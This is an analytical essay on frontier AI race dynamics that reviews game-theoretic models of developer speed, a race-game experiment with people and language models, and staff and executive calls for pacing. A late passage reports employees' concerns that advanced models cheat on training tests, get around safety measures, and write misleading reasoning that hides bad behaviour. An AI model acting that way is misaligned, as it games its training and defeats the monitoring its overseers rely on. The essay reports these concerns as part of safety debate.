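*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the race in calendar time over a *takeoff period*, which starts with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each divide their compute (chips, data centres and electricity) among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Each developer spends 5 percent of its compute on safety research, chooses a fixed share for capability research at the start, and uses the rest to serve customers.

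Delay lowers risk by giving developers more time to learn about safety before they reach each level of capability, but it also raises risk by keeping them at each level longer, exposed to whatever danger remains. In Gan's calibration, a year of learning cuts the hazard at every later level by 64 percent. Gan adds up the hazard over the whole period to get the *cumulative hazard*, *H*. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 − exp(−*H*), so a cumulative hazard of 1.39 gives a probability of 75 percent.

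How much would another month have to reduce the cumulative hazard for a developer to accept it? Gan calls this amount the hurdle.

If a common rule delays all three developers by a month, none of them gains on the others. Each collects its profits a month later, which reduces their value by the monthly discount rate *r*, or 0.25 percent. The developers should therefore accept the delay if it cuts the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025, which Gan writes as 0.25 percent.

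Now suppose one developer considers waiting a month while the other two carry on:

1. Its own work accounts for a third of the hazard, so the cumulative hazard falls by only a third as much as it would if all three waited.
2. It still loses 0.25 percent by collecting its profits later.
3. It also falls behind. Half of the industry's value is a prize for the winner, and the three developers share the other half equally. A month's delay cuts the developer's chance of the prize from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent, which costs it another 2.5 percent of its expected payoff.

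The total loss from waiting is 2.75 percent. A developer that waits alone gets only a third of the reduction that a joint delay would bring, so the joint reduction must be at least 3 × 2.75 = 8.25 percent to make waiting worthwhile. This is 33 times the 0.25 percent needed under the common rule.

The general formula for the racing hurdle is *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, where *N* is the number of developers, π is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ measures how much a head start helps. Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by exp(κ). Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a year's lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. Against two rivals who are level with each other, that lead gives a developer a 55 percent chance of the prize.

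At racing speed, another month of delay by everyone would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent. That is just the minimum reduction for which a racing developer would accept a month's delay, so no developer slows down any further.

| Regime | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.25 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
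| No contest for the prize | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | n/a | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Without a contest, the prize still exists but goes to a developer picked by lottery, so arriving early doesn't help anyone win it.

The research shares in the middle rows are very small because compute doubles every six months and quadrupling the compute spent on research only doubles its pace. Halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent delays the end of the takeoff period by only about four months. To extend the takeoff period to 69 months, developers have to stop almost all capability research and rely on the growth in compute for further progress. A government might be unwilling to go that far. The last row shows that a one-year delay would reduce the risk by 28 percentage points, to 47 percent.

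The common rule maximises the developers' joint payoff, so this comparison covers the first half of step 4, what the participants would prefer. It leaves out customers, whose interests would favour a faster pace than the common rule sets because they would wait more than four extra years for the best models. It also leaves out everyone else who would lose in a catastrophe, and their interests would favour a slower pace.

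Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, counts the services that customers lose, but models only one developer and no race. A regulator limits those losses and sets a deadline for each new capability. At the baseline limit, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without delaying capabilities. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by at most one more percentage point. So when customers' losses are limited, slowing capability research may add little to the benefit of moving compute to safety research.

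That result may not hold in a race. When Gan raises every racing developer's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the developers increase their research share from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk falls only to 54 percent. This is why the White House Accord of September 2026, which audits safety but does not limit speed, does not slow the race in Gan's model.

### The contest and the shared hazard

The racing hurdle is higher than the common rule's for two reasons. The first is that developers are competing for the prize. The second is the *hazard externality*, which arises because a developer that goes faster also puts its rivals' profits at risk but considers only the risk to its own.

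The share of the extra risk attributed to the contest depends on whether it is removed first or second. Removing it first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent. A common rule would lower it to 6 percent, so the contest seems to account for 91 percent of the gap. If each developer must first count the full hazard that its own research adds, the probability falls from 75 to 33 percent. Removing the contest then lowers it from 33 to 6 percent, which is only 39 percent of the gap.

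Whichever cause is removed first accounts for most of the reduction in the racing hurdle, because the two causes multiply. The hurdle is 3 × (0.25 + 2.5) = 8.25, where the 3 comes from the hazard externality and the 2.5 from the contest. Removing only the contest lowers it to 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, and removing only the externality lowers it to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75.

It's like asking how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width.

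Gan attributes 65 percent of the gap to the contest, averaging the results of removing it first and removing it second. That figure assumes a 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed. If the probability is 25 percent, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap when removed first and 20 percent when removed second, an average of 44 percent. The contest matters less when the danger is smaller because developers then have less reason to slow down, even without the contest.

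### More competitors

Adding competitors raises the hurdle in Gan's model, both because each developer bears a smaller share of the hazard and because there are more rivals to take the prize from:

| Developers | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 81% |

These figures assume that the number of developers doesn't affect the total hazard at a given speed. If each new developer adds its own hazard instead, developers may each slow down as more enter, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five.

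The bottom row also shows that the model leaves out the need for sales. Four developers put 95 percent of their compute into capability research and 5 percent into safety, leaving none for customers. A real company that did this would have no sales. Gan's developers can do this because they care only about what they get at the end of the takeoff period.

Adding competitors usually makes outcomes worse in all three models that vary their number, even though the models represent competition differently. In Gan's model each new developer brings its own compute, while in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model developers divide a fixed pool. But all three start from the assumption that coming first is worth a great deal. If customers could easily switch to a better model a few months later, coming first would be worth less and κ would be lower. Halving κ in Gan's model cuts the risk with three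 developers from 75 to 49 percent.

### Publishing everything

Suppose every developer published its capability findings immediately, so that all of them worked from the same frontier. Nobody could get ahead. If one developer slowed its research, it would delay all of them equally, so its share of the reduction in hazard would match its share of the loss from the delay. Both causes of racing would disappear, and developers would slow to the pace a common rule would set, without anyone enforcing it.

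In practice, publication would fall short of this. A developer that published with a lag would keep a head start until then, and it could also do some research in private. Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, who would also read the findings. It also leaves out terrorists or criminals who might use the findings, because Gan interprets the hazard as misalignment.

*Racing to the Precipice* gives a reason to doubt even the ideal version. In its model, the strongest team's safety level is its lead divided by *e*. If publication made all teams equally capable and everyone knew it, the lead would be zero and the winner would take no precautions. The two models disagree because Gan assumes that publication removes any way of getting ahead, while Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams can always get ahead by skimping on safety. Which model is closer to the truth depends on whether a developer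 with the same findings as everyone else could still win by, say, testing its model for two weeks instead of three months.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend sharing technology to reduce hostility. If sharing reduced hostility (*e* in their model) to zero, nobody would have a reason to skimp on safety.

### Holding back alone

We can use Gan's formula to work out which of the two games from the first section these developers are playing. In this table, "race" means spending 50 percent of compute on capability research and "hold back" means spending 0.06 percent. A payoff of 1 is what a developer would get for certain if it had no chance of the prize, no risk of catastrophe and no delay.

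| | Other two hold back | Other two race |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds back** | 1.59 | 0.34 |
| **Developer races** | 2.24 | 0.48 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma because racing has the higher payoff in both columns, although all three would get more than three times as much if they all held back than if they all raced. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the payoffs stay in the same order but differ less. If the prize were awarded by lottery, holding back would have the higher payoff in both columns.

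The table holds the other two developers' speeds fixed, but they might respond. When one developer cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what a common rule would achieve. The developer that holds back also reduces its own chance of winning the prize from a third to about 1 percent. A smaller cut hurts its chances less but also lowers the risk less. If one developer cuts its research share to 10 percent, the probability of catastrophe falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do.

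When one developer slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too if the prize is large enough compared with what every developer keeps, and speed up if it is smaller. Gan's baseline is exactly on the boundary between the two. Gan's developers also choose only once, so none of them can punish a rival that speeds up later. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic. In their model, a firm that can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach can lead its rivals to slow down too, leaving them all better off.

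### What Gan assumes

The racing row in Gan's results is an input to the model. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing developers spend half of their compute on capability research, then set κ so that this is their best choice. The model therefore can't establish whether developers are racing, or how fast. It can only show what would change if they were racing at that speed for the reasons it includes.

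For some inputs, no value of κ works. The fit fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because the same danger is packed into less time, so each extra month of exposure is more dangerous and delay is worth less. In a nine-month takeoff, a developer would do better by almost stopping or by going as fast as possible than by spending 50 percent. The fit also fails if a 12-month pause would leave the risk above about 49 percent, or if more than about 79 percent of the danger comes from having a powerful model rather than from training the next one. These failures don't mean that the race would stop. When Gan keeps κ at 0.075 and shortens the takeoff period to nine or twelve months, developers go as fast as they can.

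Gan's argument has a more awkward problem if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent. At 10 percent, another month of delay would cut the cumulative hazard by only 0.63 percent, which is less than the 0.75 percent hurdle that applies even without a contest. Developers would then move faster than Gan assumes even if they had nothing to win. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5 to 10 percent. They don't assume a takeoff at full speed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but many researchers may put the risk in the range where the contest doesn't explain developers' speed.

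Gan also assumes that safety knowledge grows at a constant monthly rate, however capable current models are, and that half of this learning needs no dedicated compute. If researchers could learn little about controlling an advanced system until they had one to study, a delay before that point would be worth less. If they learned nothing during the delay, it would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down.

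### A race game for people and language models

The models above assume that developers work out their best strategy and follow it. Experiments can test whether people do this. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had people play a simple AI race game in pairs, and Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues gave the same game to language models in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026).

In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe without seeing the other's choice. Safe moves a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earns more points each round: 2.4 instead of 1 if the opponent plays Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the opponent plays Unsafe. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and tied players split them.

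The winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability is the fraction of rounds in which the winner played Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. In the 60 percent version, a winner who played Unsafe in six of nine rounds has a 40 percent chance of losing everything. The loser always keeps the points from each round.

Pham and colleagues compared 340 records of human play with 420 from seven language models, 60 for each. This table shows how often each group played Unsafe in the first five rounds:

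| Players | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average but did not necessarily play like a person. A clustering algorithm found eleven common patterns of play in the records. People showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 showed only two, each beginning with both players choosing Safe.

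The human results are more useful for the argument about racing. People were more likely to play Unsafe if their opponent had just done so or if they themselves had fallen behind, which fits the claim that rivals push each other into taking risks. But people responded less sharply to danger than theory predicts. In a model where successful strategies spread through a population, Unsafe play falls from 98 percent to 2 percent when the maximum risk rises from 60 to 90 percent. Domingos and Han found no clear difference in how often people played Unsafe at those two risk levels.

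The language models may not have understood the game, which makes their choices hard to interpret. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension with a separate, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 59 percent overall. It answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22 percent of questions about how a round would change the state of the race and 17 percent of those about expected payoffs.

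The models' choices also depended heavily on the prompt. Among the models tested this way, describing the company's executive as very risk-seeking rather than very cautious raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. In people, attitude to risk, measured in a separate test, barely predicted how often they played Unsafe.

Increasing competition by adding players had no consistent effect on how often the models played Unsafe. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84, 87 and 84 percent. This is only weak evidence against the formal models, because adding players also changed the payoffs and made the prompts longer.

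The experiment also can't show how fast real companies would develop AI. Its players had no shareholders, regulators or customers, and they couldn't talk to each other. The setback hurt only the winner, so the game models competition but not the harm that one competitor's risk-taking can do to others.

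## When rivals would slow down of their own accord

A catastrophe would destroy the firms along with everyone else, so each has some reason to be careful. In Gan's model this reason is too weak, because a developer that holds back mostly improves its rivals' chances of winning. But developers in the model choose their speeds only once. Real companies watch each other and adjust, so one might slow down expecting the others to follow, or stay slow because speeding up would start a race.

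Two economists, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, worked out when this kind of restraint can last.

### A race in which firms can respond

In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, rises at a fixed speed *g*, slower than full speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, both firms face a risk of disaster that may grow with how far above the threshold the firm is, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing above the threshold doesn't remove the danger until safety catches up, because the danger comes from capabilities that already exist.

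A firm's profit grows with its own capability, at rate α, and shrinks with its rival's, at a lower rate β. Suppose developing at full speed adds 30 percentage points a year to a firm's own profit growth (α = 0.30) and takes 20 points off its rival's (β = 0.20). If both firms race, each firm's profit grows by 10 percent a year. If safety advances at half speed (*g* = 0.5) and both firms match that pace, their profits grow by 5 percent a year and nobody is in danger.

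Racing therefore adds 5 points to each firm's growth. A 5 percent yearly chance of losing all future profit cancels that gain, so joint pacing pays both firms more than joint racing if the hazard is above 5 percent a year. In general, joint pacing pays at least as well as joint racing if the hazard is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β).

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither firm would gain by abandoning alone. This table gives the equilibria for three constant hazards, with payoffs in years of current profit and a discount rate of 15 percent a year:

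| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Both pace | Both race | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10 | 12.5 | Racing only |
| 10% | 10 | 6.7 | Racing and pacing |
| 20% | 10 | 4 | Pacing only |

Below 5 percent, joint racing is more profitable than joint pacing, and it is also the only one of the two that is an equilibrium. The thresholds match because a firm that starts level with its rival and races earns at least as much as it would in a joint race. Its rival can't overtake it, and any slowing by the rival only raises its profit. So if joint racing is more profitable than joint pacing, either firm would break a pact to pace.

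The upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)α or 15 percent here, comes from considering a firm that is slightly ahead, right at the safety threshold, and whose rival will race whatever happens. Dropping to half speed lowers the leader's profit growth by 15 points but keeps both firms safe until the rival catches up. If the hazard is above 15 percent, the leader should slow down for as long as its lead lasts, even though it knows the race will resume, so constant racing is no longer an equilibrium.

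When the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace it in both cutoffs with an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing as valuable as it is under the rising hazard.

Between the cutoffs, the firms resemble those in the assurance game from the first section. At a hazard of 10 percent, each would get 50 percent more if both paced, but a firm that expects its rival to race should race too. A firm may lose little by finding out what its rival will do. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, then finds that the rival won't slow, gets only about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start.

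Firms can also hold each other to a slow pace by threatening to race forever if anyone speeds up. This threat is credible below the upper cutoff, and it works whenever firms do better by pacing than by racing.

Cooperation between firms doesn't always protect the public. With a hazard of 10 percent, the two firms in the example could do even better by taking turns than by pacing. One would develop dangerously fast while the other waited, and the public would be exposed to the danger during both turns. In the 3 percent row, the firms would rather race, so they aren't trapped, but the pace could still be much too fast for everyone else because the model counts only the firms' lost profits.

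#### Starting too late

Even a high hazard may not slow firms down if safety is already far behind. They would have to stop and wait, with no growth and still exposed to the danger. With a hazard of 10 percent, the two firms in the example would wait for safety to catch up if that took no more than about three and a quarter years, and would race if it took longer.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety advanced at 80 percent of full speed instead of 50, the cutoffs would fall to 2 and 6 percent, because rivals would give up less growth to stay level with it. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium no matter how close safety progress comes to full speed.

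Cooperation is easier in the model than in the real industry because the model has only two firms, and their profits grow steadily with no final prize. A firm that could win everything within a year would have little to fear from a rival that retaliated afterwards. The model also assumes that safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, although a company under pressure might take researchers off safety work.

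### Progress that rivals can't see

Companies can see the models their rivals release, but often not the ones they keep internal. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. If the lag is six months, a firm that secretly moves from half speed to full speed gains the equivalent of three months' work at full speed before its rival notices. The rival can then speed up to match, but it can never close the gap.

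Hidden progress does the most damage when firms are only just willing to pace. In the running example, pacing can survive a lag of almost six years if the hazard is 10 percent, about one year if it is 6 percent, and about six months if it is 5.5 percent. Pacing fails whatever the lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and it can survive any lag if the hazard is above the upper one.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing internal progress, for example by admitting evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. This would shorten the lag only if rivals, and not just the company's own board, learned what the evaluators found. The model also assumes that an undeployed system poses no risk, so the only harm from secrecy is weaker cooperation. In reality, an internal system could cause harm before any rival knew it existed.

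### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues list five factors that make a company more willing to develop responsibly in the expectation that others will too. One is trust, meaning how likely the company thinks others are to cooperate. The other four correspond to the four payoffs a company can receive in a two-company game.

In the assurance game from the first section, a firm went slow if it was more than 50 percent confident that its rival would. Changing any one of the payoffs as follows lowers that to 33 percent:

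| Factor | Outcome for the firm | Old payoff | New payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Both go slow | 3 | 4 |
| Low exposure | It goes slow alone | 0 | 0.5 |
| Low advantage | It goes fast alone | 2 | 1 |
| Shared downside | Both go fast | 1 | 0.5 |

In the prisoner's dilemma from the same section, trust can't help until the shared upside rises far enough or the advantage falls far enough.

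In 2026, the shared downside looks like the most favourable factor. The heads of several frontier developers have said publicly that AI could escape human control. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of disaster at 10 percent or more, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called it "definitely non-zero". Anthropic has also warned investors that an accident at any developer could bring regulation on all of them.

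Trust is a weaker reason to slow down. Altman, Hassabis and Musk all voiced support for Amodei's call for pacing, but voicing support is easy, and none of them can check what happens inside the others' companies. Companies also have a reason to return whatever trust or distrust a rival visibly shows them. In 2018, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. Such a promise can reassure a rival only if both companies would recognise when it applies.

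In *An easy coordination problem?*, AI Impacts researcher Katja Grace (2026) finds it odd that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei haven't arranged a mutual pause, given how powerful they are and how dangerous they say AI is, and asks what stops them. She grants that China's leader would have to take part, but doubts that anyone has tried very hard to persuade him. Her question is fair if the main obstacle is trust, but weaker if each of the four would rather race while the others pause.

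Exposure, the amount a company loses by holding back alone, is harder to judge. It is severe in Gan's model, but Askell and colleagues point out that companies often gain by arriving second. A follower can build on the leader's research, see what customers want and wait until the rules are clearer. If that holds for AI, exposure would be lower than in the race models.

The advantage a company could gain by racing alone is probably the biggest obstacle to a voluntary slowdown. When rivals are close, a short burst of speed can change who leads, so breaking a pact is more tempting. A joint slowdown could leave the companies better or worse off, since it would protect very valuable businesses but delay the revenue their investors are waiting for.

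Repeated dealings usually help rivals cooperate, because a company that cheats can expect retaliation later. Askell and colleagues add that very rapid progress would weaken this effect. A company that expected to be far ahead within months might not care how its rivals behaved next year.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) starts with an ordinary arms race. Building weapons costs 1 unit, and a side that builds alone takes the other side's 10 units. Building is the better choice whatever the other side does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

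She then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance of destroying everything, which costs each side 10. One side's expected payoffs become:

| | Other side refrains | Other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Refrain** | 0 | −10 |
| **Build** | −1 | −6 |

Now each side should do what the other does, as in an assurance game. With her other numbers unchanged, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of destruction is below 45 percent and an assurance game between 45 and 90 percent. Above 90 percent, a side should refrain even if the other builds. As the hazard rises in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the game changes in the same order.

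Grace made up the payoffs, so the percentages mean nothing in themselves. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* gives a more general rule. Let *W* be the value of building an advanced AI first and keeping control of it, and *D* the loss if the winner's AI escapes control. If the rival holds back, building alone is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, where *q* is the chance of losing control. Holding back is worth 0. So building alone stops being attractive when *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*):

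- If doom is as bad as winning is good, the crossover is 50 percent.
- If doom is 9 times as bad, it is 10 percent.
- If doom is 99 times as bad, it is 1 percent.

The post is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that AI can't work like nuclear deterrence unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". A country that holds back can still retaliate against a nuclear attack, but in Ash's view it couldn't retaliate against a rival that had secretly built a controllable superintelligence. According to the post, how bad it would be to lose doesn't affect the crossover, which depends only on what a side would do if the other held back.

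That is correct, but each side needs more trust in the other when losing is worse. Suppose the chance of losing control is 20 percent, doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and each side is equally likely to win a race. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a side should hold back when it is at least 44 percent confident that the other will. If losing is five times as bad, the threshold rises to 71 percent. Ash's fear of secret development is therefore a reason to want better inspections, even in a game where both sides would prefer to stop.

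A reader of the post objected that the benefit of winning might be as large as the harm from doom, or larger. Someone who expects to die of old age might see fast AI progress as a chance to live far longer. For that person, *W* is large and the crossover could be above 50 percent. The author replied that government officials probably don't think this way but that the heads of AI companies might.

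Also, the players in both games choose whether to build a dangerous system at all, while companies mostly decide how soon to build one. Three more months of testing might lose a company its lead and remove only a small part of the total risk. So two companies could agree that neither should ever build such a system, yet each could still prefer to skip the extra testing whatever the other did. This is one way to reconcile the post with Gan's model, in which near-total restraint is a losing move for each developer even at a 75 percent probability of catastrophe.

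#### Going slowly when the other side races

Grace also argues that racing can be a mistake when the rival is certain to race. In her example, an AI built without safety work has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and another 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future. A player that puts all its effort into safety cannot come first, but half of its safety work also protects the rival's AI.

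A simplified version of her calculation scores outcomes from 0 for extinction to 100 for the best possible future. An AI built without safety work scores about 86 on average, whoever builds it. A fully safe AI built by the rival scores about 95 rather than 100, because the rival might use it badly. If the player races, the expected score is about 86. If the player works only on safety, the rival wins with an AI that is halfway to fully safe, which scores about 90, so the player should go slowly even though it will lose the race.

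This works because the player cares how the world turns out and thinks the rival's victory would be almost as good as its own. For a company that cared only about profit and would earn nothing if it lost, racing is worth about 43 on average, from an even chance of winning about 86, while pure safety work is worth 0. An executive at that company who mainly wanted to stay alive would side with Grace, since the safety work halves the chance of doom from 7 to 3.5 percent.

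Grace says her models probably aren't very good, but they show that a rival's decision to race doesn't by itself determine what a self-interested player should do.

### Disagreement instead of a trap

Another explanation for fast development is that companies think it's a good idea. Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, argued that everyone might privately consider the race mad but be afraid to urge caution. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the essay, disputed that this was a coordination problem.

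Barnett argued that human extinction would kill the engineers and investors too, so a company can't push that harm onto outsiders the way a factory pushes waste into a river. He added that the main benefits of AI, such as higher incomes and new medicines, would reach people everywhere, whichever company came first. He also argued that the companies hold billions of dollars in equity that a catastrophe would wipe out. He concluded from Jones's model that developers choose different speeds because they disagree about how valuable growth is and how quickly the risk rises.

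The point about extinction is true, but rivals could still be trapped, since slowing down alone may barely reduce the danger if the others carry on. The benefits also aren't all shared. The companies care a great deal about who gets paid, and some of their leaders care about who gets the power, even if patients may not care whose AI cures them. Jones's model has a single decision-maker, so it can't show whether competition changes anyone's choice.

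An ordinary difference of opinion about the risk could still decide whether a firm feels trapped in a race or prefers to race. In the running example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms prefer racing if the hazard is below 5 percent a year. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5 to 10 percent for the total risk. Spread evenly over five years, that is 1 to 2 percent a year, so firms with those beliefs would prefer to race. Amodei's suggestion of 25 percent would be about 5.8 percent a year, just enough to make them want a joint slowdown. The five years and the growth rates are invented for illustration.

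If companies go fast because they underestimate the danger, better evidence could slow them down without a treaty. Grace compares this to eating sand, which people everywhere avoid without an agreement because nobody gains from it. If companies already agree about the danger and race anyway, more evidence of the same danger may not be enough to slow them down.

#### Do companies lobby for limits on everyone?

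One test of the disagreement view is whether developers lobby for limits on all of them while going as fast as they can in the meantime, as they would be expected to if they wanted to go slower together. A proponent who proposed this test knew of no such lobbying at the time, and took its absence as a sign that the companies didn't want a much slower pace.

The calls for pacing in 2026 make that harder to maintain, but a call for limits is weaker evidence than lobbying for a particular rule. To pass the test now, a company would have to back a binding limit on the speed of its own development as well as its rivals', and use its money or political influence to get it adopted. Support for the White House Accord wouldn't count, because the Accord doesn't limit speed. Support for a licence that the company already qualified for and smaller rivals couldn't afford wouldn't count either.

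A company's competitive position matters too. A leader might welcome a freeze because it would preserve its lead, and Fudenberg and Koh note critics' warnings that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents and their profits. Support would be more convincing from a company that expected the rule to give it no advantage over its rivals.

Companies that fail the test may still want a common limit. Lobbying for one is itself a collective-action problem, since the company that pays for the campaign gets no more protection than those that stay silent. Companies might also doubt that the government could enforce a limit abroad.

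### When the most optimistic developer decides

When several parties disagree and any one of them can act alone, the most optimistic one tends to decide for everybody. Philosophers call this the *unilateralist's curse*. Suppose five developers are considering a system that would do more harm than good, and each has a 20 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it's worth building. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one goes ahead.

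Competition makes the curse worse. Once the optimist starts racing, the more cautious developers in an assurance game do best by racing too. They may then accept risks they would never have taken first, since the optimist has already endangered everyone and each of them adds only a little more risk. Askell and colleagues warn that cautious companies will be less willing to cooperate if they expect others to underestimate the risk.

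The disagreement side replies that optimists are sometimes right. If a system would do more good than harm, the freedom to act alone makes it almost certain that someone will build it. Vetoes create the opposite problem. If five parties each have a veto and a 20 percent chance of wrongly objecting to a good system, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one of them will block it. Those who block it may also escape the harm they cause. A legislator could win votes at home by delaying a medical AI that would have saved patients in other countries.

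Requiring a majority of the five to agree would cut both kinds of error to about 6 percent, but only if their mistakes were independent. Developers read the same research and hire from the same small pool of people. If all five always made the same mistakes, the error rate would be 20 percent under any of these arrangements.

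## What employees, executives and the public say they want

Step 4 of the argument claims that AI can develop faster than most participants want. The race models take those wants as given. In 2026, employees, executives and members of the public all said what they wanted, but a wish for slower development can mean several different things. Three questions to an employee of a frontier developer would separate them:

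1. Would it be better for every developer to slow down than for none to?
2. If the others slowed down, should your company slow down too?
3. If the others carried on, should your company slow down anyway?

| View | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a general slowdown but would take advantage of one | Yes | No | No |
| Wants to slow down if the others do | Yes | Yes | No |
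| Wants to slow down regardless | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doesn't want a slowdown | No | No | No |

The first row is the prisoner's dilemma and the second is the assurance game. People in either row can truthfully say that they want everyone to slow down, so we can't infer from this whether they would keep an unenforced agreement. People in the third row don't need an agreement.

### The employees' letter

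The signed statement *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. It says society therefore "may need the option to buy time".

The signatories asked for the tools to slow AI development, which is compatible with all four rows of the table. Someone who thinks the current pace is fine might still sign in case it becomes too fast next year.

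Some signatories went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would give the world much-needed time, and that nobody was willing to stop alone. He clearly answers yes to question 1 and predicts that others will answer no to question 3.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the letter helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Common knowledge means that each company knows the others see the need, and knows that the others know it does too. In an assurance game, companies may be racing only because they doubt each other, so the letter could help even if nobody learned anything new about the danger from it.

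There were 1,171 signatories in July. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) put the number at 1,386 in November. Both totals combine all the companies, so they don't show what share of staff signed at any one of them. The 1,386 signatures would be 14 percent of eligible employees if the companies had 10,000 between them, and under 3 percent if they had 50,000. At Google and Meta, the share would also depend on whether one counted all employees or only those who work on AI.

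The signatories also included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Signing was therefore little risk for an engineer at OpenAI, or at Anthropic, where the chief executive had also signed. But the senior signatories show that the concern is shared by people who know what their companies are about to build and have some say in how fast they build it.

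### Doubts about unreleased models

By November, many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Its sources were more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with debates about these models.

They gave two main reasons. First, developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at finding ways to cheat, including by getting around safety measures. Second, researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced models write down less of their reasoning, and what they write is sometimes misleading. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

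The people Mills spoke to disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. They also disagreed about keeping the strongest models for internal use.

Only a halt to training would directly slow the growth of capabilities. Keeping a model inside the company might speed that growth, because the company could use the model to help build its successor and devote less of its computing power to customers. Rivals would also know less about how far ahead the company was, which makes cooperation harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may hold back "even when it costs us". An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

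Two dozen sources are enough to show that the debate is real, but they can't show how many employees take each side, since worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist than contented ones do. It's also unclear how those who want to stop training would answer question 3, because an employee might want both companies to stop but oppose one stopping alone.

### What the executives asked for

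In his September essay, Amodei said that companies must slow the pace at which they improve AI, but added that progress "will still seem fast". In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared doing safety research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spend it on alignment.

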